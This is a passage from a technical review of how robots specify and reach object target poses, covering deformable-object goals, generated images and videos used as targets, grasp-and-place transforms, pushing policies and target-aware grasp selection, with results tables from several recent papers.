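A target cloud is also harder to obtain for a soft object than for a mug, because a program can make the mug's target cloud by moving its current points. According to *DefGoalNet* (2023), people usually either had an expert laboriously design the soft object's goal shape or pushed the object into shape by hand and recorded it. DefGoalNet is a network that learns to predict the goal cloud from demonstrations.

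### Reaching a soft target

A robot given a target cloud for a rope still has to work out how to move the rope there. *DefFlow* (Singh, Orozco and colleagues, 2026) trains a goal-conditioned policy for rope, sand and cloth, meaning a controller that receives the target cloud as an input. It also receives the current cloud, including points on the gripper. The policy predicts how all the points, on the gripper and the object, will move over the next few time steps. A standard calculation then finds the joint angles that put the gripper's points in their predicted positions.

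The network predicts the object's motion to improve training, and the robot never uses the prediction directly. Two sweeps of a paddle through sand may look almost the same but leave very different piles, so a network that must predict the pile has to learn the difference between the sweeps.

Singh and colleagues generated training data by having simulated robots grasp, drag, lift and sweep more or less at random in nearly 7,000 episodes. They then labelled the final state of each episode as its goal, so every training goal is reachable. A point cloud that a user draws might not be, for example because it would require the cloth to stretch.

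Singh and colleagues score rope and cloth differently from sand. The simulator tracks each particle of rope and cloth, so the error is the average distance between a particle and its own target. This would make no sense for a pile of sand, because swapping grains doesn't change its shape. For sand, they instead compare the whole pile with the target using measures such as Chamfer distance and intersection over union.

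| Method | Cloth: average error | Cloth: within 3 cm | Sand: overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffusion Policy with a goal | 6.6 cm | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Same network as DefFlow, gripper motion only | 6.1 cm | 32.3% | 57.8% |
| Grasp first, then move | 4.8 cm | 33.3% | not tested |
| DefFlow | 3.3 cm | 49.0% | 64.1% |

On rope, DefFlow had less than half the error of the next best method and more than twice the success rate. Predicting the object's motion clearly helps, since the method in the table's second row is DefFlow without that prediction. But the gain on sand is modest, and the cloth still missed its target about half the time. The 3 cm limit is also lenient, because it applies to the average error. If a tenth of the cloth is folded the wrong way and lies 20 cm from its target, that adds only 2 cm to the average.

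Singh and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real arm, which hung a rope on a stand, swept sand into the letters L, C and S, and draped a cloth over an object. They published videos of these runs but no success rates.

### Same outline, different folds

A plain towel can be folded in thirds by folding the left third over the middle and then the right third on top, or in the opposite order. Both folded towels have the same outline and three layers, and their point clouds are almost identical. But the free edge of the top layer is on the left in the first case and on the right in the second, and a robot that later has to open the towel needs to know which side it is on.

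The ambiguity is worse if the robot compares only outlines seen from above, a common way to score folding. *Demonstrating Cloth Folding to Robots* (2021) acknowledges that a cloth can often produce the same top-down shape in several ways, and *Learning Fabric Manipulation in the Real World with Human Videos* (2022) notes that this kind of score ignores inner layers and 3D shape. In *UniFolding* (2023), a robot smoothed out crumpled shirts and then folded them. A curled or covered sleeve hardly changed the overlap with the target outline but made the folding much harder. Short-sleeved T-shirts had better overlap scores than long-sleeved shirts, yet the robot folded the T-shirts successfully less often.

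A depth camera doesn't solve this, because it captures only the top surface. *ClothCast* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate up to four layers of cloth behind each pixel of a single depth image. Including the hidden layers reduced the Chamfer distance to the true simulated cloth from 16.4 to 13.4 mm. The result better describes how much cloth is where, but it can't determine the order of the thirds, because the layers of a folded towel are only millimetres apart and swapping two of them barely changes the Chamfer distance.

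The two towels differ in correspondence, meaning which part of the cloth each point belongs to. *ClothAtlas* (Lundell, Longhini and colleagues, 2026) recovers correspondence by fitting a mesh, a net of numbered points, to the visible part of a garment. The left cuff keeps the same numbers even when a fold hides it. The paper's simulations confirm that matching the surface isn't enough, since one of the methods compared reproduced the garment's surface fairly closely but put the numbered points far from their true positions.

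Lundell and colleagues suggest using such meshes to check goals that involve hidden layers, though they haven't yet tried it. After a robot lifted a real garment, the system located hidden points to within 10 cm in 85% of cases, compared with 36% for a method that matches visible features. The average error was 8.3 cm, which may be small enough to choose where to grasp next but is still too large to tell which of two touching layers is on top.

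Even a perfectly labelled cloud may be too specific a goal for laundry, since a shirt can be neatly folded in many ways. *ClothDojo* (2026), a benchmark for folding garments with two arms, therefore has no target shape for folding. Its score combines how compact, flat and rectangular the result is, how much the material overlaps in 3D and how close it lies to the table. The score distinguished finished folds from unfinished ones with 85.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. This is enough for a user who just wants the shirt folded, but the score doesn't measure details such as whether the collar is on top.

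## Can generated images and video supply the target?

The systems in the last two sections learn where objects go by training on example placements, sometimes ten and sometimes thousands. Commercial image generators have already been trained on huge numbers of photographs of cups on shelves and flowers in vases, so several research groups now use them to draw the target.

Suppose a user types "put the cup on the top shelf". A typical system then works as follows:

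1. An image-editing model takes a photo of the shelf and the instruction, and generates a picture of the same shelf with the cup on it.
2. A second program estimates the depth of each pixel, because a generated picture has no depth readings.
3. A third program finds the cup's pixels and converts them into 3D points in the room's frame.
4. The system matches those points to the real cup, which gives a target pose or a target point cloud.

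Some systems generate a video instead and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every frame, which gives a path for each point on the object. Together, these paths are called object flow.

Step 2 is difficult because a 10 cm cup at 1 m from the camera fills the same pixels as a 12 cm cup at 1.2 m. Depth programs therefore often get the relative distances right but not the scale. Systems correct this with the real camera's readings of the scene, by finding the numbers s and b that best fit

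real depth = s × estimated depth + b

If the estimates for two shelf edges are 0.4 and 0.8 and the camera measured 1.0 m and 1.8 m, then the scale s is 2 and the shift b is 0.2 m. A cup with an estimate of 0.6 is then calculated to be 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4 m away. If that distance is 5% too large, the target is about 7 cm too far back, which may put the cup off the shelf.

### A drone that places objects

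*AeroPlace-Flow* (Mishra, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to a drone with a small arm. It prompts an image generator to keep the camera angle, the rest of the scene and the object's orientation unchanged. The generator often changes the object's size, so the system uses the picture only for the location. It finds the lowest points of the generated object and the surface just beneath them, then places a copy of the real object's point cloud there, oriented as the gripper is holding it. This removes the size error, but the method isn't designed for requests that change the object's orientation, such as laying a cup on its side.

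The team photographed 20 objects and 20 scenes, combined them into 100 placement tasks and tried five image generators:

| Image generator | Correct | Wrong position or orientation | Objects invented or removed, or scene altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 84 | 11 | 5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-Image | 73 | 15 | 12 |
| Omni-Gen2 | 63 | 20 | 17 |

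There is no column for a cup of the wrong size, since the next step replaces the generated cup.

The system found a valid target and a collision-free path from 80 of Nano Banana Pro's 88 correct pictures. Most of the other eight failed because of poor depth estimates, for example when the object had little texture or blended into the background. Mishra and colleagues' tables show 12 failures in the pictures and eight afterwards, although they conclude that most failures come from the later, geometric stage. With a weaker generator, the pictures would account for an even larger share of the failures.

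On the real drone, the picture was correct in 18 of 20 trials, the system found a valid target and path in 17, and the drone placed the object successfully in 15. Success meant placing it within 5 cm of the location the system had inferred, so the 5 cm doesn't include any error in that location.

### Letting the robot depart from the picture

*Imagine2Act* (Heng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the generated target to a learned controller as one of several inputs. To put a flower in a vase, the system generates a picture of the result and reconstructs both objects in 3D. It lines up the generated vase with the real one, which hasn't moved, and this puts the generated flower where the real flower should go. The researchers set the scale of the reconstruction by hand.

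During training, the controller pays a penalty if its movement of the flower differs from the generated one:

penalty = σ(k₁(θ − 0.1)) + σ(k₂(d − 0.01))

Here θ is the difference in rotation in radians, d is the difference in position in metres, k₁ and k₂ set how sharply the penalty rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Differences well below 6 degrees and 1 cm add almost no penalty. Because the curve levels off at 1, a very wrong picture can't dominate training.

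In simulation, the controller succeeded in 67% of trials without a target, 72% with a generated target cloud and 74% with the true final state. The generated target was nearly as useful as the true one, since the two-point difference amounts to only three or four of the 175 trials. But even the true target added only seven points, so this controller had other problems that a better target would not fix. Success with generated targets reached 79% with the penalty and with the estimated rigid transform as a further input.

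On a real arm, the full system succeeded in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 26 for the controller it builds on. Both trained on 50 demonstrations per task, so the generated pictures supplemented the demonstrations.

### Simulated targets as training data

*ForeRobo* (Wang, Chang and Liu, 2025) generates training data rather than a picture of the goal. A language model proposes tasks and sets up a simulated scene for each. A person demonstrates one finished arrangement per task, such as a kettle tilted over a cup. A program transfers that arrangement to other kettles and cups by matching the places where the two objects touch or nearly touch. This produced 41,810 target states for 106 tasks. A diffusion model trained on them predicts where each point of an object should go. When deployed, the model takes its input point cloud from a real depth camera, which avoids the scale problem.

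With a separate model for each task, the robot averaged 76% over six real-world tasks without real-world training data. It did worst at opening a drawer, which it pulled out an average of 39.5% of the possible distance. The camera was closer than in the simulated scenes and saw less of the cabinet, so the model sometimes predicted that the drawer should move inwards. When the drawer started half open, the direction was obvious and the score rose to 100%. The model also sometimes split a kettle's points between two good positions, one on each side of the cup. The system handled this by fitting a rigid transform to the more consistent group of points.

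Wang and colleagues also trained one model on all 106 tasks. It succeeded in 75% of trials when the type of interaction was familiar, even with new pairs of objects, but in none of ten trials with an unfamiliar type. It could also confuse similar requests. Its training included pouring a teabag onto a plate but not placing one there, and when asked to place an upright teabag, it sometimes predicted the pouring position. A general image generator has an advantage here because its training covers far more than 106 tasks.

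### From pictures to video

A picture of an open oven doesn't show how the door got there, but a video does. Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream2Flow*, ask a video generator for a person doing the task, because the generators they tried were worse at depicting robots. Their system ignores the person's arm movement and extracts only the object's, which the robot then tries to reproduce. (*Dex4D* (2026) feeds similar point paths to a learned controller.)

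The robot succeeded in 40 of 60 real trials. Errors in the generated video caused 12 of the 20 failures, and in about half of those, an object changed shape or a new one appeared. Tracking failed in four more trials, when the object turned sharply or left the camera's view, and the robot's own movements caused the last four failures. The robot opened an oven in eight of ten trials when Veo 3 generated the video, but in only four with Kling 2.1 and two with Wan2.1, which both sometimes made the door turn around the wrong axis.

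The table shows where each test first went wrong:

| Test | Trials | Picture or video | 3D target or path | Robot's movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, photographs | 100 | 12 | 8 | not tested |
| Mishra and colleagues, drone | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dharmarajan and colleagues, arm | 60 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

*Veo-Act* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of 28 failures in 90 simulated trials, 21 came from the video. Eight of those videos contained invented objects, eight involved the wrong object, and some had both problems. Size errors occur in video too. In one example from *ExoActor* (2026), a small umbrella became much larger.

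Depth errors can be just as serious. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, tested their conversion process on videos of successful simulated runs, where all the motion was correct. The robot repeated the task 98.1% of the time with the simulator's true depth, but only 60.4% of the time with estimated depth. The exact figures may not apply to object targets, because the system extracts the gripper's motion instead of the object's, but both kinds of system have to estimate depth.

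Of the eight video-generation models tested, SeedDance 2.0 did best, with a success rate of only 16.5%. Many of the generated videos showed impossible contact, such as an object following a gripper that wasn't touching it. A robot that copies the gripper's path from such a video fails to grasp the object.

### Filtering and correcting the videos

One remedy is to generate several videos and discard the bad ones. *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to check that the right object moves, that nothing deforms or appears from nowhere, that the motion matches the instruction and that the last frame shows the desired result. The model receives the last frame and an image of the object's tracked motion. It chose a valid video 98.8% of the time with both images, but only 42.4% of the time without the motion image, because a correct-looking last frame can follow an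 impossible movement.

After this filtering, Fu and colleagues attributed none of the failures in their breakdown to video generation. The largest sources of failure were object tracking (20.0% failure rate) and depth estimation (12.9%). But filtering only works if some of the videos are good. For an assembly task with irregular parts, only Veo 3.1 could generate a feasible video of every stage, and it was much less reliable than on simpler tasks.

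*GenVid2Robot* (2026) rejects generated motion that doesn't fit a rigid transform. This should catch a cup that stretches, but not a cup that keeps its shape and moves to the wrong shelf.

Another remedy is to follow the video less closely. Dai, Bharadhwaj and Losey (2026), in *CASTER*, compared three ways of using the same generated videos on 12 real tasks:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
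| Replay the object's motion directly | 32.1% |
| Copy the whole motion in a simulator, within the robot's limits | 42.5% |
| Copy only the important parts, using several videos | 76.6% |

In the third method, a language model picks out what matters for the task, such as one bowl's position relative to another. The system takes the median position and average orientation across the videos that passed an automatic check, and gives more weight to moments when the videos agree. The simulator searches for a robot movement that matches these features without hitting anything. The success rate at stacking bowls was 100%, compared with 14% for direct replay.

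Taking a median could bring back the averaging problem if half the videos put an object on the left and half on the right. Because the final position would vary between videos, the weights would reduce the resulting error, but they would also leave the robot with little guidance on where to put the object. The method also depends on an accurate simulation. It poured from a kettle in only 62% of trials, partly because the real kettle rotated in the gripper and the simulated one didn't.

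The automatic check was a poor guide to which generator would work best. On four of the tasks, 55 of 80 videos from HunyuanVideo-1.5 and 52 of 80 from LTX-2.3 passed the check, but the robot succeeded 79.8% of the time with HunyuanVideo-1.5 and 47.6% with LTX-2.3.

### Can people spot a bad target?

A system that predicts a target can show it to a person before the robot moves. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage of ForeRobo, saying it lets people anticipate the robot's intentions. Neither they nor the papers on AeroPlace-Flow, Imagine2Act and CASTER report a test with users.

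The closest evidence comes from *Dream.exe*, for which Zhao and colleagues had four people rate generated videos from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how well they expected the robot to do. The published averages suggest that people predicted execution fairly well. Across the 11 model versions tested, the correlation between expected and actual success is about 0.88. The paper nevertheless reports that human ratings confirm the mismatch between how good a video looks and whether a robot can execute it. AI judges' scores for physical plausibility had almost no correlation with success (−0.03). The AI judges ranked LTX 2.3 first for plausibility, while the human raters ranked it last, and it had the lowest success rate.

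This is encouraging, but it concerns averages for whole models. People could correctly rank two generators and still approve many individual videos that would fail. In *DeVI* (2026), 71 people rated videos for physical validity and other qualities, but this doesn't test whether they would stop a robot in time either.

A person inspecting the generated pictures or videos could have caught at most 12 of the 20 failures in the 100 photographed tasks, and 12 of the 20 in the Dream2Flow trials. The other eight in each test came from later mistakes. Displaying the final 3D target inside the camera's point cloud could reveal some of these, such as a cup floating above the shelf, but a 2 cm error would be hard to see.

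A proper test would show people a mix of good and bad targets, then count how many bad ones they approve and how many good ones they reject. It should also compare the generated picture with the 3D target, since the two reveal different mistakes. Until there is such evidence, a person's approval of a target is a weak reason to leave the robot unsupervised while it moves. Fu and colleagues warn that a video can pass all their automatic checks and still be physically wrong, and say they would not deploy NovaPlan without supervision.

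## How does a robot move an object to its target?

The simplest method treats the gripper and the object as a single rigid body once the fingers close. Suppose a mug stands 50 cm in front of the robot's base and 20 cm to the right, with its handle pointing forward. Its target is 30 cm in front of the base and 10 cm to the left, with the handle pointing left. The transform T between these two poses rotates the mug by 90 degrees and moves it across the table.

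The gripper pinches the rim just above the handle, at (0.54, −0.2, 0.1) metres. Applying T to that point gives (0.3, 0.14, 0.1), which is where the gripper has to be, itself turned by 90 degrees, when it lets go. In general,

G_place = T G_grasp

where G_grasp is the gripper's pose when it closes and G_place its pose when it opens. This works because the gripper's pose relative to the mug stays the same while the arm carries it.

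Simeonov and colleagues used this formula to carry out RPDiff's placements on a real arm:

1. A separate program proposes a grasp.
2. Multiplying the grasp pose by T gives the placing pose.
3. An inverse kinematics program finds joint angles that put the gripper at each of the two poses.
4. A motion planner searches for a collision-free movement that connects them.
5. The arm follows that movement, closing its fingers at the first pose and opening them at the second.

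If the planner finds no solution, the system can try another grasp or another placement. Because T gives only the end of the movement, the team also added poses for the gripper to pass through, including an approach pose like the one in RPDiff's simulator.

### One target for different robots

T describes how the object moves and contains no information about the arm. RPDiff's models were trained in a simulator without a robot, and they later supplied transforms for a real arm with a two-finger gripper. A different arm would need its own grasps, inverse kinematics and motion planner but could use the same target, whereas a recording of joint angles would not work on an arm with different proportions.

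Still, not every robot can reach every target or hold every object. In *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026) tested nine grippers on 21 household objects in simulation, with 5,000 possible grasps for each pairing of gripper and object. No gripper was best for every object. The narrow ones often collided with the object, while the wide ones were more likely to let it slip.

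### What the plan takes for granted

The formula assumes a rigid object that doesn't slip. When a gripper lifts a towel by one corner, the robot can infer little from the gripper's pose about where the rest of the towel is. If a mug tips by 10 degrees between the fingers during the lift, it arrives tipped by 10 degrees, even though the arm moved exactly as planned.

The robot also has to know where the object is to begin with. Tedrake introduces pick and place with a red foam brick and leaves the problem of finding the brick to the next chapter. In practice, as Manuelli and colleagues noted in 2019, systems that use target poses typically rely on a program that estimates the object's current pose. If the true pose is X, the estimate X̂ and the target X*, the robot calculates T = X*X̂⁻¹. Provided the object doesn't shift as the fingers close, its final pose is

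X*X̂⁻¹X

which equals X* only if the estimate is correct. An error of 5 mm in locating the mug becomes an error of 5 mm in placing it, and specifying the target to a tenth of a millimetre wouldn't help.

The last assumption is that nothing changes after the camera takes its picture. RPDiff's real arm worked in open loop, so if someone had nudged the mug, the gripper would have closed where the mug used to be. Simeonov and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a closed-loop policy that could recover from disturbances. Another remedy is to plan the gripper's pose relative to the object instead of the room. *Object-Centric Task and Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2019) points out that such a plan stays valid when the object moves, so a controller that tracks the object can continue without stopping to replan.

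### How much does an error in the starting pose cost?

Errors in the estimated pose first affect the grasp. Burde and colleagues took grasps that worked when the robot knew the object's exact pose, then repeated them using poses estimated by a program. With FoundationPose, 89.9% of the grasps still worked, but with MegaPose only 59.4% did, because the fingers more often closed on empty space or held the object too loosely. Success depended much more on errors in position than on errors in rotation. The test was lenient in one way, because the object floated in mid-air and the simulator switched on gravity only after the fingers had closed, so a clumsy approach couldn't topple it.

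Even accurate pose estimates can make grasps less reliable. Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, combined real photographs with simulated grasps. In each of 2,579 test scenes, the robot simulated 16 possible grasps on the object's estimated pose and chose one. FoundationPose estimated the poses with median errors of 4.4 mm and 1.9 degrees, and 99.7% of its estimates passed the usual ADD test, which allows an average error of 10% of the object's diameter. The chosen grasp succeeded in 79.1% of scenes, compared with 85.6% when the robot had the recorded true pose. Adding random errors of about 5 mm along each axis to the true pose cut success to 75.9%, although 95% of the altered poses still passed the ADD test.

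Sarowar and Kim recovered this loss by planning for likely errors in the pose estimate. Their system looks up the errors FoundationPose made on similar images with known poses and uses them to generate 16 plausible poses for the object. It then picks the grasp that works best across all of them. Success rose to 85.9%, about the same as with the true pose. In cluttered scenes where other things partly hid the object, the method recovered only two thirds of the loss. It also needs about 10 seconds of processor time per scene, compared with 0.7 seconds when using a single estimate.

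Some hands tolerate errors in the estimated pose better than others. Joyce and colleagues tested an older pose-estimation program, DOPE, whose median errors for a mustard bottle were 23 mm and 27 degrees. In simulation, a gripper with two parallel fingers picked up the bottle in 0.9% of trials, while an underactuated hand, which has fewer motors than joints so that its fingers can adapt to the object's shape, succeeded in 54.9%. *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* (2025) also reports better results for the underactuated hand, with success rates for individual objects ranging from 3.8% to 100%.

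However, all four studies measured grasping, and a hand that can grasp an object despite an error in the object's estimated position won't necessarily place it accurately. If the hand closes around a bottle that is 2 cm from its estimated position, the bottle may still be 2 cm out of place when the hand lets go. The robot has to look at the object again after grasping it, as the connector-plugging robot did when it used one of its cameras to view the plug in the gripper.

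### Pushing an object without a grasp

Sometimes the robot cannot grasp the object. A cube may be in the corner of a bin, where the walls block the fingers, or a box may be too wide for the gripper. The robot can still push, tilt or flip the object, but these motions are difficult to plan in advance because their results depend on friction and weight. An alternative to planning is a goal-conditioned policy, trained by trial and error in simulation, that uses a new observation of the object after every push.

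Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *HACMan*, built such a policy for moving objects in a bin to a target pose. It receives the goal as an arrow for each point on the object:

Δxᵢ = xᵢ′ − xᵢ

where xᵢ is the point's current position and xᵢ′ its target. If a 10 cm cube has to slide 20 cm to the right, every arrow is 20 cm long and points right. If it has to turn on the spot, the arrows differ in length and direction from point to point.

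For every visible point on the object, one neural network proposes a push that would start there, and a second estimates the push's long-run reward. The robot touches the point with the highest estimate, pushes, withdraws and takes a new picture. It has ten pushes to bring the average arrow length below 3 cm. This average is called the ADD measure, and the reward is its negative. The 3 cm limit is fairly loose, since a 10 cm cube in exactly the right place could be rotated about 34 degrees from its target orientation and still pass.

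In the hardest simulated tests, with varied objects and arbitrary stable target poses, HACMan succeeded 85% of the time on its training objects. A more conventional policy, which moves the gripper in small increments without first choosing a contact point, succeeded less than 2% of the time. On new kinds of object, HACMan succeeded 83% of the time with ten pushes and 95% with thirty.

The robot had to learn that the shortest way to the target isn't always a good one. In one example, it pushed an object away from the target to make room to flip the object. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version to consider only the immediate reward, success fell to 29%. This version often moved the object to the target position but didn't match the target orientation.

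They also tested other ways of giving the policy the same goal:

| Form of the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| An arrow for each point | 85.4% |
| One shift and rotation for the whole object | 80.8% |
| A separate target cloud, with no matches | 15.3% |

The arrows are only slightly better than a single transform. Removing the correspondence causes the large drop, because the policy then has to infer which way the object must turn.

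A simulator provides the correspondence between the object's points and the target's, but a real robot has to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues matched the camera's view to the target cloud using registration, which aligns two point clouds by their shape. In 200 trials with ten unfamiliar objects, the real arm succeeded 50% of the time. The rate was 70% when the object only had to slide or turn on the table and 40% when it had to tip over or stand up.

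The system counted 122 trials as successes, a rate of 61%, but in 22 of them the alignment was badly wrong and the object wasn't at its target. With one red bottle, it counted 13 successes in 20 trials, but the bottle reached its target in only four. Bad alignment during a trial also leads to bad pushes. Zhou and colleagues describe alignment (registration) errors as the most noticeable cause of failure.

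The arrows also apply only to the object that has a target. With five other objects in the simulated bin, the policy's success rate fell from 83% to 58%, and it tended to shove the other objects aside.

### Adjusting the grip along the way

*Dex4D*, from February 2026, trained a controller in simulation on 3,200 objects, using a four-fingered hand that can change its hold during the movement. The hand first had to lift an object to a random target pose. Each time it succeeded, the simulator set another target within 10 cm and about 29 degrees of the last one. The controller wasn't trained specifically to pour or stack, but it can do both given a suitable series of targets. On the real robot, those targets came from generated video.

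For each point on the object, the controller receives six numbers, three for the point's current position and three for its target position. This is the same information as a point and its arrow in HACMan. When the developers processed the current and target clouds separately, which discards the pairing between their points, the average success rate in simulation dropped from 60% to 20%.

They compared the controller with NovaFlow, a system that uses planning. NovaFlow fits a rigid transform to the matched points and moves the arm accordingly. It was designed for two-finger grippers, so they let it start from a grasp made by their own controller. The table shows average success on six simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each.

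| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| NovaFlow, following a fixed plan | 34.5% |
| NovaFlow, recalculating the transform at every step | 43.7% |
| Dex4D | 60.0% |

Checking the object's position during the movement improved the planning method by about 9 percentage points. The trained controller's further 16 points probably come in part from its use of the fingers. After the grasp, the planning method moves only the arm, so an object that starts to slip keeps slipping, whereas the trained controller can tighten its grip or grasp the object again.

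On a real arm, Dex4D succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and the recalculating version of NovaFlow in 24. The difference was clearest in pouring, where Dex4D succeeded in eight of 20 trials and NovaFlow in none. The fingers hid most of the cup, and the few points that remained visible were too noisy for NovaFlow to calculate the cup's rotation. Dex4D's training had prepared it for this by hiding about half of each object and then most of the points on its upper part. Its controller can work with fewer than ten visible points, but not if the tracking software loses the object completely, which was one of the main causes of failure.

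The controller gets feedback only about the object in the hand, so if someone moves the plate while the robot is carrying broccoli to it, the robot continues to the plate's old position. The developers suggest generating a new video plan in such cases but haven't implemented this.

The method doesn't depend on a particular hand either. The developers trained a controller for a different robotic hand in simulation. That hand needed its own controller, but the goal format, rewards and training schedule stayed the same.

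### Comparing clouds without matching their points

HACMan and Dex4D need matched points, so they depend on registration or tracking. In June 2026, Dighe and Dantu tested whether a robot hand could turn an object to a target orientation without matched points.

They first trained a network to convert a point cloud into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. The training used pairs of clouds that showed the same object in two known orientations, and minimised

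(‖φ(P₁) − φ(P₂)‖ − θ)²

where φ(P₁) and φ(P₂) are the two embeddings and θ is the angle between the orientations in radians. If two clouds show a pear turned by 30 degrees, for example, their embeddings should be 0.52 apart. The distance between the embeddings then indicates how far the object still has to turn, even though the two clouds consist of different points in a different order.

The policy for the hand receives the embeddings of the current and target clouds, the centre of each cloud, and readings from the hand's joints. It doesn't need the object's pose when it runs, but training did, because the simulator calculated rewards from the true pose.

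Dighe and Dantu tested the policy on a simulated hand with 20 motorised joints, viewed by three depth cameras. The objects were a peach, a pear, a Rubik's cube and a tuna can, with 100 trials each. They compared it with policies that received other information about the object. One learned from raw point clouds by copying the actions of the policy that received the object's true pose. The table gives the range over the four objects and omits the number of steps for policies that often failed.

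| Information about the object | Successes per 100 trials | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| True pose | 100 | 25 to 92 |
| Raw clouds, copying the true-pose policy | 100 | 42 to 129 |
| True arrows, as in HACMan | 100 | 48 to 314 |
| Embeddings | 100 | 71 to 154 |
| Pose estimated by FoundationPose | 33 to 58 | |
| Arrows estimated by registration | 22 to 37 | |

Both policies used the same type of network and received the exact target orientation. They differed only in whether they received the object's true current pose or an estimate of it. Using the estimate reduced successes from 400 out of 400 to 192. An exact target helps only as far as the robot can tell where the object is now, which is unusually difficult when the hand's fingers cover the object.

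The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of estimated poses in general. Dighe and Dantu trained that policy with true poses and used FoundationPose's estimates only in the tests, so the policy could not learn to cope with errors. Dex4D's results suggest that training with noisy and missing data can help.

The policy that used the embeddings was also slower, taking 1.7 to 3.4 times as many steps as the one with true poses. It was slower than the copying policy on all four objects. It was faster than the policy with true arrows on two objects and slower on the other two. Dighe and Dantu's training curves indicate that longer training would make it faster.

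How the embedding is trained is essential. When the researchers replaced their own network with Point-MAE, a general-purpose network for point clouds, the policy learned nothing. Point-MAE's output changed when the object turned, but the size of the change didn't reliably indicate the angle. Their network represents rotation well but isn't designed to preserve shape. One network produced the embeddings for all four objects, but each object needed its own policy.

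The four objects were also relatively easy to handle, because Dighe and Dantu chose ones that a policy with true poses could learn to turn reliably. In preliminary tests, fingers got stuck in mugs and scissors, spoons and knives fell out of the hand, and a power drill was too large to turn. Near-symmetric objects are also difficult, because their point clouds can look alike in different orientations. For example, turning a clamp by 110 degrees about one axis changed its embedding in almost the same direction as turning it by 135 degrees about another. The researchers didn't train policies for such objects, or test any of the policies on a real hand.

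## Does the target determine the grasp?

A target pose does not specify where the robot should hold the object. But the object and the hand move as one body once the fingers close, so the grasp determines where the hand must be when the object reaches the target pose. A grasp that works for lifting the object may be unusable at the target because the hand would collide with a wall.

Suppose a book stands upright on a table. It is 4 cm thick and measures 15 cm from the spine to the far edge, where the pages open. Its target is on a solid-backed shelf 20 cm deep, with the spine flush with the front of the shelf. The robot can pinch the covers near the spine or near the far edge, and both grasps lift the book equally well. In either grasp, the fingertips overlap the book by 3 cm and the hand extends 10 cm beyond the edge it holds.

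- If the robot holds the spine, its hand ends up in the open air in front of the shelf.
- If it holds the far edge, its hand has to fill the space from 15 to 25 cm behind the shelf's front. The back panel is at 20 cm, so the placement is impossible.

If the target had the spine facing the back panel, only the far-edge grasp would work. Even with the right grasp, the 4 cm book needs a 6 cm gap between its neighbours, because the gripper has a finger 1 cm thick on each side. If the gap is narrower, the robot has to let go of the book while 3 cm of it still sticks out, then push it in.

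People take the target into account when they choose a grasp. *Choosing Actions* describes an experiment in which students used their right hand to pick up a horizontal bar and stand one end of it on a target. According to *Manual (a)symmetries in grasp posture planning*, a review of research on grasping, the students used an overhand grasp if the right end had to go on the target and an underhand grasp if the left end did. The bar started in the same position each time, so the difference came from the target. Both grasps let the students finish with the thumb up, and *Choosing Actions* reports that they found the thumb-down posture uncomfortable.

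### How often does a good grasp fail at the target?

Liu, Patamia and colleagues tested this in simulation with 30 objects (cans, mugs and boxes) in 1,235 scenes, some with one or two obstacles. Every grasp they supplied had already passed a lifting check. A placement counted as a success only if the object was in its target pose after the arm released it and it settled.

With a free choice of targets, 97.89% of cases had a solution, but with a fixed target only 50.58% did. In the other 937 of the 1,896 fixed-target cases, the robot had grasps that could lift the object but none that could place it at the target.

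These shares depend on the supplied grasps as well as the targets. Each target had about 25 grasps, and a target for which none of them worked might have been possible with a different set. So the 50.58% doesn't mean that half of all target poses are impossible for the arm.

A working grasp in the set is only useful if the robot picks it. The table compares ways of choosing which grasp to try first in the fixed-target cases that had a solution.

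| How the robot ranks the grasps | First choice works | One of the first five works | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 65% | under 0.001 s |
| Can the arm reach the final hand pose? | 33% | 72% | 0.03 s |
| Does the hand hit anything at the target? | 53% | 82% | 0.6 s |
| Both checks | 55% | 82% | 0.7 s |
| Full motion planning for every grasp | 60% | 75% | 32 s |
| Learned ranking | 80% | 98% | 0.03 s |

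The third row shows the bookshelf problem. Checking only whether the hand would overlap a surface or an obstacle in its final position nearly doubles the success rate compared with choosing a grasp at random. Full planning takes about 50 times as long but adds surprisingly little to the success rate. It checks whether a path exists, but not whether the object will still be in the right pose after the arm carries and releases it.

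The learned ranking uses a neural network, trained on the simulated outcomes, to estimate the probability that the planner will find a path and the probability that the rest will go well if it does. Multiplying the two gives the score, so a grasp with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. *Optimizing Robotic Placement via Grasp-Dependent Feasibility Prediction* (Liu, Dazeley and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's previous system, which learned only from geometric checks of reach and collisions, for a single box.

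The most useful input was the object's pose relative to the hand. Without it, first-choice success on separate validation cases fell from 81% to 65%. Removing the target point cloud, a copy of the object at its target, but keeping the target pose as numbers lowered success by only about one percentage point.

The network can also predict when none of the supplied grasps is likely to work. It correctly identified 94% of the fixed-target cases without a solution and wrongly rejected about 5% of those with one. A robot could use this prediction to decide when to look for more grasps or request another target. This matters because the 80% in the table excludes unsolvable cases. With those included, the first choice would complete about 40% of placements with a fixed target and 84% with a choice of targets.

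Training and testing used the same objects in different scenes, so these figures don't show how well the ranking works for unfamiliar objects. The real-world test also used familiar objects, but with a different model of arm and no retraining. It had 27 cases, nine each for a foam brick, a can and a mug. For each case, the robot checked its five highest-ranked options with a motion planner and carried out the first that passed. It completed 13 cases, failed during the movement in three and found no usable option in the other 11. The ranking was at fault in three of those 11, because a later search found a feasible option further down the list.

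### Why a can has more than one target pose

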